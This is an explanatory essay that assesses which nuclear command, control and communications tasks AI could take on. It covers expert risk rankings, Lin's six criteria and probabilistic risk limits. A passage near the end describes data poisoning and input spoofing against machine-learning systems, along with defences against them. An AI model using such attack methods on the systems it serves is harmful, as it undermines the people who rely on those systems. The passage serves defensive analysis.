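# Which nuclear command and control tasks AI can safely do

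## Nuclear command and control and the tasks within it

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons by a national leader through a chain of command. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, computers, procedures and people used to exercise that authority. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. Artificial intelligence can be used in NC3, for example in a radar station, a maintenance depot or a briefing room, but people disagree about which of these uses leave the leader's authority intact.

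The United States publishes more about its arrangements than other nuclear-armed states do, so much of the literature uses American categories, which do not fit every country. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from a US think tank, describe India and Pakistan as placing nuclear decisions under councils led by their prime ministers, and China as running a simpler system with little Cold War hardware to work around. The American system is large, and much of it is old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a budget forecast of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising them from 2025 through 2034. Whoever designs the replacements has to decide where to allow AI.

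Two demands, together called "always/never", govern the design of nuclear command and control. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) states that the military must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, whatever the conditions, and that no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls these demands positive control and negative control. They conflict because a lock that stops an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one, and a shortcut that gets an order through a damaged network also gives a false order another route. An AI component can therefore help meet one demand while making the other harder to meet.

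### The five functions

The U.S. Department of Defense divides nuclear command and control into five functions: force management, situation monitoring, planning, decision-making and force direction. It lists them in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters.

Force management means assigning, training, deploying, supplying and maintaining nuclear forces. Its tasks include predicting when a missile part will fail, moving spare parts to a bomber base and reporting which weapons are ready for use.

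In situation monitoring, officers and analysts collect and assess information about friendly forces, enemy forces and events abroad. This function includes intelligence sorting, in which software chooses which images, signals or reports a human analyst sees first, and warning assessment, which means judging whether an attack is under way and of what kind. Many analysts accept AI in intelligence sorting but object to it in warning assessment, so a function's name is a poor guide to the risk of using AI in it.

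Planning includes targeting. U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces, nominates targets together with the regional commands. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimates how well each target would withstand a nuclear explosion, and planners then match weapons to aim points. Much of this is arithmetic. Planners multiply three probabilities to get the probability of arrival (PA): that the weapon system works (WSR), that it survives an enemy strike before launch (PLS) and that it gets through the defences (PTP). Multiplying the result by the probability of sufficient damage on arrival (PD) gives the damage expectancy (DE):

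$$PA = WSR \times PLS \times PTP, \qquad DE = PA \times PD$$

With invented values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9 for the three parts of PA, and 0.9 for PD, the damage expectancy is about 0.69. A planner who wanted more certainty might assign a second weapon to the same target. A computer can do the multiplication, but deciding how much damage is enough, and how much harm to civilians is too much, is a different kind of task. Saltini and colleagues also describe "adaptive targeting", in which AI would reorder targets as new intelligence arrives, so that a task done slowly in peacetime would be done within minutes during a crisis.

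Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons. Someone has to connect the leaders in a conference and brief the president on what a strike would achieve and its legal and diplomatic consequences. Software can display the options. Tools that describe a situation or offer options to decision-makers are called decision support.

Force direction means carrying out the decision. Staff write and authenticate an order, and crews unlock and launch the weapons. Force direction also includes halting an operation that has already begun.

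Message routing serves several functions. The same networks may carry sensor data to the people who assess it, advice to the president and orders to the crews, so the importance of a routing fault depends on the message. Cortino and Murphy warn that the functions will also blur in a crisis, as leaders and operators try to reconcile conflicting inputs under time pressure. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, lists a different five functions from the handbook and combines the management and direction of forces into one. The handbook's list is more useful for sorting tasks because it separates repairing missiles from launching them.

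### From alert to launch

If a missile were fired at the United States from Russian territory, infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff. Software automatically generates an alert when the signal exceeds preset thresholds, such as those for the strength of the heat signature or the shape of a ballistic path. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would watch for the missile in the middle part of its flight.

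The radar matters because the two kinds of sensor fail in different ways. The satellite measures heat and the radar measures reflected radio waves, so a single fault or natural event is unlikely to make both give false readings. The Congressional Research Service calls confirming an attack with two physically different sources "dual phenomenology". Public accounts differ on how strict the rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. The U.S. Department of Defense says only that two sources "help clarify" what is going on. Hays says that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president.

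The next step is assessment at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together. Staff and software combine the sensor reports and intelligence, and operators check the automated displays by calling the sensor sites. Computers do much of the work up to this point, but a person, the commander of NORAD, judges whether the information is valid and how likely it is that an attack is in progress. According to Hays, the United States has kept the job of characterising an attack separate from the command that carries out strikes, to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

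If the evidence holds up, more senior people join a series of conferences over secure lines, including the president, the Secretary of Defense, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the most senior US officer. The Secretary and the Chairman advise, but only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this power to August 1945, when President Harry Truman took authority over nuclear use for himself. The National Security Council first codified it in 1948, and a Department of Defense report to Congress restated it in 2024. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule a president's order, as a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority explains.

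A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase called the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president chooses a plan or, if there is time, asks STRATCOM for an alternative, and then proves his or her identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit".

The Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM turn the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order. Pre-programmed software can already compose such messages once a person has decided. The order goes out over several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. Crews check it against sealed codes they hold, and two people must act together. On most US weapons, an electronic lock called the permissive action link must also open before the weapon can arm. Hays points out that designers meant these locks to slow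 the process and leave room for human oversight, which is hard to reconcile with software tuned for speed. Once a land-based missile has left its silo, nobody can disable it.

All of this has to happen in very little time. According to Hays, an intercontinental attack would give 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic weapons would give only minutes. The Congressional Research Service gives a flight time of about 30 minutes for a missile from Russia and half that for one from a submarine closer to the US coast. It also reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. With a 30-minute flight, that leaves roughly 20 minutes for everything else, from the first satellite detection to the crews' final steps, and the paper does not divide this time further. With a 15-minute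 flight, five minutes would be left for those tasks if the president took the full 10.

These limits apply only if the president wants to fire before the attack lands. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack and before the attacking warheads explode. A president can also wait for the first explosions, or ride out the whole attack and retaliate with what survives. US plans contain elements of all three options, according to Hays, and the government is deliberately vague about which it would follow. (Hays uses "launch under attack" for firing after the first explosions, while the Congressional Research Service uses it for a prompt launch before most of them.) Critics of prompt launch argue that the haste could start a war by accident, and they cite past false alarms. Defenders reply that no president has to use the option, and that a president would be unlikely to interpret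 an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. The choice matters for AI because a warning tool is much less dangerous if officials have hours to check its output than if they have ten minutes.

### Kinds of AI and degrees of human control

Computers have processed US warning data since the 1950s, and some writers call all of this processing AI. Most of it is rule-based, meaning the software follows instructions that people wrote, such as to raise an alert if the heat exceeds a certain value and the path is ballistic. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile early warning relies on rule-based systems, which pass their detections to human operators for validation. Nuclear planners have historically preferred software whose logic they could see, predict and verify. In a deterministic system, the same input always gives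 the same output, and engineers can look for the rule or faulty part that caused an error.

In machine learning, by contrast, engineers feed an algorithm records of, say, thousands of pumps, some of which broke down, and the algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit the records. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and they are hard to inspect. Such a system can find patterns that no person would have thought to specify. It can also fail on cases unlike any in its data, and its operators may be unable to predict which ones.

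A language model is a machine-learning system that produces text and can analyse, advise or act through other software. The same model might summarise intelligence reports and draft courses of action. This breadth makes it useful to a headquarters staff but much harder to test than a program that does one job.

The difference matters for certification, which Hays describes as a formal process meant to ensure that an NC3 system performs exactly as intended, even under attack, and adds no ambiguity or error to the chain of command. Engineers can hold a finite set of written rules to that standard, but learned behaviour is harder to certify. Whether AI is safe for a task can also depend on the kind of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop where 30 specialists counted early warning among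 the low-stakes uses, but they had in mind rule-based software that merges data streams. They saw more risk in using generative AI, which includes language models, for communications and intelligence.

Human control comes in degrees as well. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Read literally, "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to warning and advice. But where the loop starts is open to interpretation. Software in the US warning system raises the first alert unaided, and people review it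 before anything follows. Their review is a weaker safeguard than it seems if they are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

### The differentiated position

Many analysts judge AI in nuclear command and control task by task. They think it may be acceptable, and sometimes an improvement, in maintenance, logistics, message routing and intelligence sorting, but that it is dangerous in warning assessment, targeting and launch. This position raises the questions of what principles its supporters use to distinguish acceptable tasks from dangerous ones, and whether those distinctions hold in practice when the tasks share data, software and staff.

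## Expert rankings of the tasks by risk

Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, charted benefit against risk for four uses of AI in NC3: reliable communication, early warning, decision support and automated retaliatory launch. A fifth box on the chart covered fully autonomous nuclear weapons, which would find their own routes and targets. They wrote the paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Jill Hruby had run Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and M. Nina Miller was a doctoral student in security studies.

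The colour of each box showed a further judgement about strategic stability. A change is stabilising if it lowers the pressure on nuclear-armed states to strike first or to build more weapons. Green marked the uses most likely to be stabilising, red those most likely to be destabilising, and yellow and orange those that need careful thought.

Reliable communication ranked as the most beneficial and stabilising use, with the least risk. Hruby and Miller considered using AI to spot cyberattacks on the network and to find the best route for a message at any given moment, including after an attack. They argued that if a damaged network can recover quickly, an attack on it is less likely to push leaders into nuclear escalation. They still wanted the military to try such software in less critical networks first, because every AI component gives hackers something new to attack. Automated retaliatory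 launch ranked as the riskiest and most destabilising use in NC3, because a failure could itself be a nuclear attack.

The experts called decision support relatively low in risk and likely to be stabilising, though in need of more research. It included tools that sift information, for example by picking out the frames of drone video that an analyst should look at, and tools that develop possible responses. The experts were unsure that leaders needed AI to develop responses, because ordinary software can already calculate the blast, radiation and other effects of a strike. They also worried that a wrong analysis could pass from conventional forces' systems into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

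The experts found early warning harder to rank because their answer depended on the sensors. They thought that with today's satellites and radars, AI that combines the data faster would probably be stabilising if engineers could manage its errors. That would be hard, because real data on missile attacks are scarce, so engineers would have to train the software partly on simulations, and an officer might not notice a wrong result in the few minutes available.

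New warning sensors could make war more likely even if they work perfectly, a risk that a ranking based only on malfunctions would leave out. Satellites that track hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and show up late on ground radar, would give the United States more warning, but Russia would probably see them as part of a missile defence. Satellites that spot mobile missiles being readied could frighten a country with a small arsenal into launching on warning or planning to fire first.

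### Opportunities and uncertain effects

The US State Department's arms control bureau paid for three more assessments, all published in 2023. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, collected opportunities. They wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and consulted officials, academics and AI researchers under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous. At a workshop in San Francisco, experts named nine areas where AI might help:

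- nuclear weapons security
- survivability, by making jamming less effective
- integrated air defences
- navigation, particularly without GPS
- better targeting data, including weather data
- planning, distribution, responsibility and effectiveness
- image processing to detect weapon movements or launches, including for early warning
- cyber offence and defence
- decision support

This list does not rank the areas by risk, since an area could appear on it because a military would gain something there, even if the danger was great. The same experts warned that AI could shorten the time for decisions and that people might come to rely on decision support uncritically.

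CNA, a US research organisation, tried to trace how each use of AI could raise or lower nuclear risk in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023). The researchers began with sources in English, Russian and Mandarin, then imagined the AI-equipped nuclear forces that the United States, Russia and China might have in about 2035. They presented these forces to two groups of specialists, each of which spent a day working through a conflict scenario. The researchers then sorted the results into effects that would increase nuclear risk, those that would reduce it and those that could do either.

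Maintenance is the usual example of a safe use of AI, but McDonnell and colleagues place it among the uses whose risk is uncertain. Software that predicts when parts will fail makes missiles more likely to work and keeps more of them ready to fire, and nobody can be sure how a leader with a readier force would behave in a crisis. The ranking follows from their definition of risk, which covers failed attempts to use nuclear weapons and deliberate decisions to escalate, as well as accidents.

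They placed early warning among the uses that could reduce risk, because better warning could give leaders more time. They cited the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when at least 36 hours passed between a U-2 spy plane photographing Soviet forces in Cuba and analysts alerting senior officials. They also suggested software to send launch orders to crews faster and speed up the checks that an order is valid. Crews need 5 to 15 minutes to execute an order, so any time saved there could give the president longer to decide. However, faster checks might leave less chance to stop a false order, which could raise the risk of an unauthorised launch.

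Decision support appears under all three of CNA's headings. An AI system trained on peacetime data might recommend a nuclear response to a massive cyberattack, failing to recognise that in the middle of a bloody war a cyberattack could be a step towards de-escalation. But a system designed to avoid escalation might have helped President Kennedy in 1962, when, according to McDonnell and colleagues, most of his advisers made recommendations that would have led to nuclear war. The researchers could not say whether the overall effect of AI in nuclear operations would be good or bad. In *AI and Nuclear Operations*, CNA's short summary of the project, they concluded that such uses are "not intrinsically risky", and that the risk depends on the function, the technology and its relationship to the people who use it.

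Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, studied the five countries that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The European Leadership Network, the think tank she worked for, commissioned reviews of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing, and she added American sources. In each country, she found officials or experts who saw a use for AI in early warning, intelligence, decision support, targeting and communications. This interest is not evidence that those uses are safe, but it does mean that the pressure to adopt AI extends to the tasks that worry people most.

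According to Saltini, a fault in software that chooses communication routes might do minimal harm, while a fault in a system linked directly to strategic decisions could do a great deal. Russian writing treated AI as especially valuable for processing radar data, where malfunctions posed comparatively little danger, whereas Chinese analysts thought AI too immature to support nuclear decisions.

She also graded the technology itself, and large language models worried her most because they are opaque and unreliable. She wanted the five powers to agree on a moratorium on putting high-risk models into NC3. Fifteen months later, in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), she argued that the risk depends on more than where a military uses AI. An image-recognition model that nobody can inspect would be very risky in early warning if officers had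 no other way to verify its output. The same model could be beneficial alongside a second system if its makers had largely fixed its errors and security flaws.

### The 2025 workshop

The Federation of American Scientists held its workshop on 27 February 2025, with 30 participants from government, universities, think tanks and funders. They agreed that AI in maintenance and force management carried little risk and could make the weapons safer. They also considered early warning low-stakes, assuming the software was rule-based. They saw possible uses for AI in communications, to verify who had sent a message and whether a signal was genuine, and in intelligence, to combine data from satellites, other sensors and human sources. They became more worried about both areas when they considered generative AI.

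Planning, targeting and decision support ranked in the higher-risk group. To improve war plans, AI would need a great deal of data on enemy forces, geography and threats. Participants noted that this data would have to come from observed fact, because theory or biased information would make the plans more dangerous. They said little about targeting, so its high rating has less support. They spent most of the discussion on decision support. The tools that worried them included ones that would predict an adversary's behaviour or work out what the adversary thinks US forces know.

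The table compares the five assessments. Saltini's column combines her 2023 and 2025 papers, and a dash means the source gave no separate rating.

| Task | Hruby and Miller, 2021 | Wehsener and colleagues, 2023 | McDonnell and colleagues, 2023 | Saltini, 2023 and 2025 | Federation of American Scientists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | – | – | Uncertain effect | – | Little risk |
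| Communications | Lowest risk | Opportunity | Could reduce risk | Little harm from a fault in routing | Useful, but riskier with generative AI |
| Intelligence sorting | Relatively low risk, as part of decision support | Opportunity | Could reduce risk, as part of early warning | Beneficial if narrow and backed up | Useful, but riskier with generative AI |
| Early warning | Depends on the sensors | Opportunity | Could reduce risk | Depends on the model and the checks | Low stakes if rule-based |
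| Planning | Manageable risk, with war-gaming | Opportunity | Uncertain effect | Useful in war games | Higher risk |
| Targeting | – | Opportunity | Uncertain effect | – | Higher risk |
| Decision support | Relatively low risk | Opportunity | Uncertain effect | Great harm from a fault near strategic decisions | Higher risk |
| Launch decision | Highest risk | – | – | All five powers reject full automation | Off limits |

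The experts agree most clearly about the launch decision. Nobody in these five assessments recommends letting a machine make it, although a few writers elsewhere have proposed automated retaliation. Among the safer tasks, communications has the broadest support.

The evidence that maintenance is a low-risk use of AI is weaker than its reputation suggests, since only two of the five assessments rated it, and they differ. One presenter at the 2025 workshop thought that AI in logistics and predictive maintenance posed little if any risk to stability or control, while McDonnell and colleagues also considered what a leader might do with a readier force. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), which is not one of the five, lists predictive maintenance as an opportunity, but it also lists planning, which was in the workshop's higher-risk group.

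### Why the experts disagree about the middle

Opinions on decision support range from relatively low risk in 2021 to higher risk in 2025, partly because the technology changed. Hruby and Miller wrote before language models were widely used. The reporting period for CNA's study ended in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and McDonnell and colleagues described the AI systems of the time as narrow and brittle. By 2025, the Federation's background papers discussed generative AI that could recommend military action. A low risk rating for software that sorts drone video does not apply to a language model that writes the president's options.

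People also mean different things by "AI". McDonnell and colleagues used a broad definition that covers any computer doing work usually associated with intelligent beings. By that definition, early warning systems have used AI for decades, so it is too late to debate whether to introduce it. Someone who uses the word only for machine learning is discussing a change that may not have happened yet. Saltini found general confusion among policy specialists about what AI is and how its different kinds might affect NC3. Wehsener and colleagues reported that policymakers knew too little about the technology to identify ways of evaluating it.

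The term "early warning" is just as imprecise. Hruby and Miller divided it into detecting a launch, issuing a warning and characterising the attack. McDonnell and colleagues added strategic warning, which means noticing signs of preparation such as new construction or unusual vehicle movements around a nuclear site. Analysts might have days to find a mistake in strategic warning, but they have only minutes to find one about missiles already in flight.

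The low rating from the 2025 workshop covered only rule-based merging of data. In a background paper for the same workshop, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that funded the event, argued that people would be unlikely to contradict an AI system that reported a nuclear launch. He also doubted that they would have time to verify its conclusions independently.

The two views are compatible because merging radar tracks by written rules is a different task from telling officers that an attack is under way. Analysts who want AI kept out of early warning usually mean the second task, warning assessment.

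Even with better definitions, the experts would disagree about how AI affects the time leaders have to decide. Supporters of AI in warning and decision support expect faster analysis to give leaders longer to think. Some participants in the 2025 workshop agreed that a longer window would help, but others feared that quick answers from a machine would encourage quick decisions. McDonnell and colleagues described both possibilities. If only one country speeds up its analysis, its leaders may gain a few minutes. If its rivals do the same and also speed up their attacks, everyone may end up with less time. The rankings cannot show which effect would be larger, because that depends on how officers and rival governments would behave.

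### How much weight the rankings can bear

Panels of specialists are good at finding ways for a system to fail. A nuclear planner may know that dust and fallout from one explosion can interfere with a second weapon aimed nearby, and an AI researcher may know that a program told to maximise damage to the first target will ignore this unless told to account for it. McDonnell and colleagues described such a case. It is also informative when people who disagree about nuclear weapons in general reject the same use of AI. But these judgments don't yield probabilities, and the ratings in the table are best read as informed guesses about where problems might arise.

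The groups were small, and they overlapped. Two people wrote the 2021 ranking. CNA used its two workshops to generate hypotheses, not to measure how many experts held each view. The Federation reported a consensus on maintenance without giving a vote count. The same State Department bureau sponsored all three 2023 studies. Wehsener and colleagues and Saltini both thanked the same outside reader, Wyatt Hoffman, for comments on their drafts. Saltini later wrote a primer on NC3 with Philip Reiner, one of Wehsener's co-authors. The Federation's background papers reproduced the nine areas from San Francisco and cited Hruby. Such links are normal in a small field, but they mean the five assessments are not fully independent.

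Secrecy also limits these rankings. Hruby and Miller said that they had hypothesised most of the uses they described from general knowledge of AI and nuclear systems. Saltini wrote that public documents allow only an approximate understanding of NC3. CNA's researchers put the chance that China was pursuing AI for early warning and attack characterisation at "roughly even", which they defined as 45 to 55 per cent. The Federation's workshop was unclassified, and officials with access to classified details might rank the tasks differently.

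The rankings also can't be checked against outcomes, because no nuclear war has ever tested a forecast about AI in NC3. Nor have the experts agreed on a way to score the risk. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no official process or metrics for judging a proposal to use AI in NC3, or for comparing it with a change in doctrine that might achieve the same result more safely. Saltini has proposed a scoring system, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a more formal method. For now, the best available checks are indirect, such as the history of false alarms and experiments on how people use machine advice.

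Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the Federation's work on global risk, has observed that experts agree more about specific applications than about principles. In a paper for the 2025 workshop, he wrote that opinions on AI in NC3 largely follow "traditional theological lines", meaning people's existing beliefs about nuclear weapons. The same people become more constructive when they discuss particular uses. For example, someone who distrusts automation in nuclear operations may have little objection to software that predicts when a component will fail.

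This is one experienced participant's impression, and the table only partly supports it. Experts agree about launch but remain far apart on planning and decision support. One reason may be that these labels are still too general. "Decision support" could mean a weather map or a recommendation to fire. Wolfsthal gave an example of how small the differences can be. A green box reading "missile fueling identified" conveys much less urgency than a flashing red one announcing launch preparations, even if both are based on the same satellite image.

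He suggested that experts stop trying to grade every component of NC3 and start with the uses that nearly all informed observers consider unacceptable or impossible to assess. That would rule out AI with launch authority fairly quickly. Warning and decision support would take longer, because experts would first have to break them into tasks narrow enough to judge.

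## The criteria that separate acceptable from dangerous uses

Breaking warning and decision support into narrower tasks helps only if there is some way to judge each task. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who works on technology and national security, offers six conditions for judging them in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. A use of AI is less risky if it meets any one of these conditions, and the case for it is stronger if it meets more of them.

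### Lin's six conditions

- The stakes are low. If mistakes do little harm, a military can gain experience and improve the software before it tries anything serious. A wrong maintenance forecast may be a minor inconvenience, whereas a wrong recommendation about how to respond to an attack could be disastrous.
- Companies are doing something similar. The military can then borrow their experience and their measures of success, although civilian software doesn't always fit military needs.
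- People have time to review the output. Planners who choose targets in advance can check what the software suggests. In real-time targeting, someone has to decide at once.
- There is a clear ground truth, meaning a right answer to compare the output with. AI is better suited to finding an efficient route than to recommending a course of action or judging what an adversary intends.
- The AI is separable from the rest of the system, so people can carry on competently if it fails.
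- There is a way to limit the worst failure. People must be able to recognise the danger and stop it by means that don't depend on the AI. Lin's example is a missile that an AI launches by accident: the risk is smaller if someone can disable the missile afterwards. He adds that this is no argument for letting AI launch missiles.

The ground-truth condition follows from how machine learning works. Lin describes it as fundamentally statistics, in which a trained system finds correlations in its data but can't give a causal reason for its answer. Its operators can recognise a bad answer only by comparing it with something they know to be true. A maintenance engineer can do this by inspecting the pump, but an officer who reads that a rival government intends to attack has no comparable way to check.

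Time for human review helps little if the reviewer has no information to check. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), people who supervise a neural network may lack both the information and the time to challenge a wrong decision. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether operators should see only an algorithm's conclusion or also the raw data behind it. An operator might find five minutes with a satellite image more useful than an hour with a one-line summary of it.

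Lin calls the six conditions incommensurate, meaning there is no common unit for trading one against another. For example, nobody can say how many extra minutes of review would make up for the lack of a commercial counterpart. He advises policymakers to check which conditions a use meets and then judge the use as a whole.

### Applying the conditions to seven tasks

The table applies Lin's conditions to seven tasks in a system like the American one. Lin makes the three judgements marked with a dagger. The other 39 are the present author's, and someone with access to classified details might change several of them.

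| Task | Low stakes | Commercial counterpart | Time for review | Clear ground truth | Separable | Worst failure can be limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Yes†: a mistake is usually an inconvenience | Yes: airlines forecast part failures | Yes: engineers have days or weeks | Mostly: the part fails or it doesn't, though replacing it early hides the answer | Yes: crews can go back to fixed schedules | Yes: inspections continue anyway |
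| Message routing | Depends: a late supply request matters less than a lost launch order | Yes: telecoms companies route traffic automatically | No: software picks a route in a fraction of a second | Yes: the message arrives or it doesn't | Partly: operators must keep the old fixed routes working | Yes: launch orders go out over several routes at once |
| Intelligence sorting | Depends: a missed image may be trivial or may show preparations for an attack | Yes: companies sort images and documents | Partly: analysts can check what the software picks but may never see what it drops | Partly: analysts can confirm that a truck is a truck, but importance is a judgement | Yes: analysts can sort by hand, more slowly | Partly: analysts can sample the discarded material but will miss some |
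| Warning assessment | No: a false alarm could lead to a nuclear launch | No: no company assesses nuclear attacks | No: officers have minutes | No: nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack | Partly: officers can still call the sensor sites | Partly: leaders can wait for the first explosions if their forces would survive |
| Advance target planning | No: a bad plan could kill many people needlessly | Partly: delivery firms plan routes but don't choose targets | Yes†: planners can check each choice | Partly: planners can simulate a flight path, but no test shows how much harm is acceptable | Yes: planners can use older software | Yes: people can reject a plan before any war |
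| Real-time target selection | No: an error could send a warhead to the wrong place | No: there is no close civilian equivalent | No†: commanders must decide at once | No: a mobile target may move before anyone confirms it | Partly: crews can fall back on planned targets | No: nobody can disable a land-based US missile in flight |
| Launch | No: a mistake could start a nuclear war | No: nothing comparable exists | No: avoiding the delay of review is a reason to automate | No: the decision is moral and political | No: the AI would be the decision-maker | No: nobody can disable a land-based US missile in flight |

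Predictive maintenance passes and launch fails, no matter which conditions one thinks matter most. Warning assessment and real-time target selection also do badly, as neither clearly meets any of the conditions. The other three tasks have mixed results.

Message routing and advance target planning clearly meet three criteria each, so counting criteria doesn't separate them, even though the experts at the 2025 workshop considered planning riskier. Each task passes because a criterion it meets makes up for one it fails, but those criteria differ between the two. Nobody can review a routing decision that takes a fraction of a second, but operators can check whether the message arrived and resend it another way. A bad target plan could kill a great many people, but planners may have months to find the mistake. Warning assessment has much less to make up for its failures, because the stakes are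 extreme, the time is short and there is no record of real attacks to learn from.

Civil nuclear regulators use a simpler scheme that picks out much the same combination. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sorts uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does by itself. If a failure could be serious but people can verify the output before acting on it, the regulators want a robust process for verifying it. If people can't verify it in a reasonable time, either the AI has to work properly or a sturdier system has to catch its failures. Under this scheme, advance target planning would need thorough checking, and warning assessment in a country that plans to launch on warning would need a sturdier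 system to catch the AI's failures.

The regulators also give an example of a use whose risk is easy to miss. A nuclear power station's operator might use AI to decide which turbine maintenance to skip. With less maintenance, the turbines might shut down unexpectedly more often, which would shut down the reactor and put extra strain on its safety systems. By the same reasoning, software that postpones repairs to a warning radar could do more harm than software that postpones repairs to a truck. The first "yes" in the table therefore depends on which equipment the software covers.

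People who agree about AI's role in launch decisions still disagree about some other proposed uses. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, argues that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. But he wants the US military to use language models to understand escalation pathways, the chains of events through which a conflict could grow. Analysts would have plenty of time to review this work, but much of it would be guesses about an adversary's intentions, which Lin considers inherently risky for AI to make. The six conditions don't settle whether this use is acceptable, because one favours it and another counts against it.

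### Criteria missing from Lin's list

Many analysts also consider how close a task is to the decision to launch, because fewer people and procedures remain to catch a fault near that point. The distance is hard to judge in practice, and the US promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't resolve that difficulty. Depp and Scharre ask whether it would be enough for a person to pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president, or if someone would have to understand the data and form an independent judgement.

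AI can also add to nuclear risk from outside nuclear command and control, so judging a use only by its distance from the launch order would miss some dangers. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, its leaders might see the attack as the start of something much worse. Similarly, Saltini argues that a malfunction or manipulated data in an intelligence platform outside NC3 could affect nuclear decisions.

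Another criterion is resistance to deception, and none of Lin's six conditions mentions an adversary. Hruby and Miller describe two ways to fool a machine-learning system. In data poisoning, the attacker slips misleading examples into the training data, and the owner may not notice until the system makes a mistake. In spoofing, the attacker alters the finished system's input, for instance by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the software misclassifies it. Hruby and Miller want the military to test for both before deploying AI in a nuclear system and to keep testing afterwards, but they wrote in 2021 that the methods for this were at a very early stage.

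Depp and Scharre suggest a defence modelled on dual phenomenology. Two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, would check each other. Its value depends on how different the two systems really are. Two image-recognition models trained on the same satellite archive might both misidentify the same decoy.

Someone proposing to use AI should also show that a simpler change wouldn't bring the same benefit. Meeting Lin's conditions can show that a use is fairly safe, but that isn't a reason to adopt it. The Canadian, British and American regulators cite an engineering principle that technology should be as simple as the job allows, so that engineers can understand how it might fail. AI may needlessly complicate a simple system. If a headquarters wants warning messages to arrive sooner, for example, a second communications line might be enough, and engineers already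 know how lines fail.

### A limit for the whole system

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose limiting the estimated probability of an accidental nuclear launch for a whole configuration of AI, ordinary software and people, instead of declaring some functions suitable for AI and others off limits. As an example of a limit, they suggest less than 1 in 10 million per year. A country could use AI for any function as long as the complete system stayed below the limit.

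The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. US regulators once relied mainly on prescribing safety features, such as backup systems, without working out how likely any particular accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers map the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. By 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. With a goal like this, the regulator can let the designer decide how to meet it. The Commission gives the example of a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or an automatic device opens it.

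For nuclear command and control, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard. Saltini and Pan start theirs with an AI system that reports a threat that doesn't exist. Backup systems might correct the report automatically. If they don't, operators might check it against the original sensor data. If the operators miss it as well, the false report moves on and becomes the basis for recommending a strike. The accident happens only if every safeguard fails. Analysts would repeat the exercise for every initiating event and add up the results:

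$$F = \sum_i f_i \prod_j q_{ij}$$

Here $F$ is the expected number of accidental launches per year, $f_i$ is how often initiating event $i$ occurs, and $q_{ij}$ is the probability that safeguard $j$ fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. When $F$ is very small, it nearly equals the yearly probability of an accidental launch.

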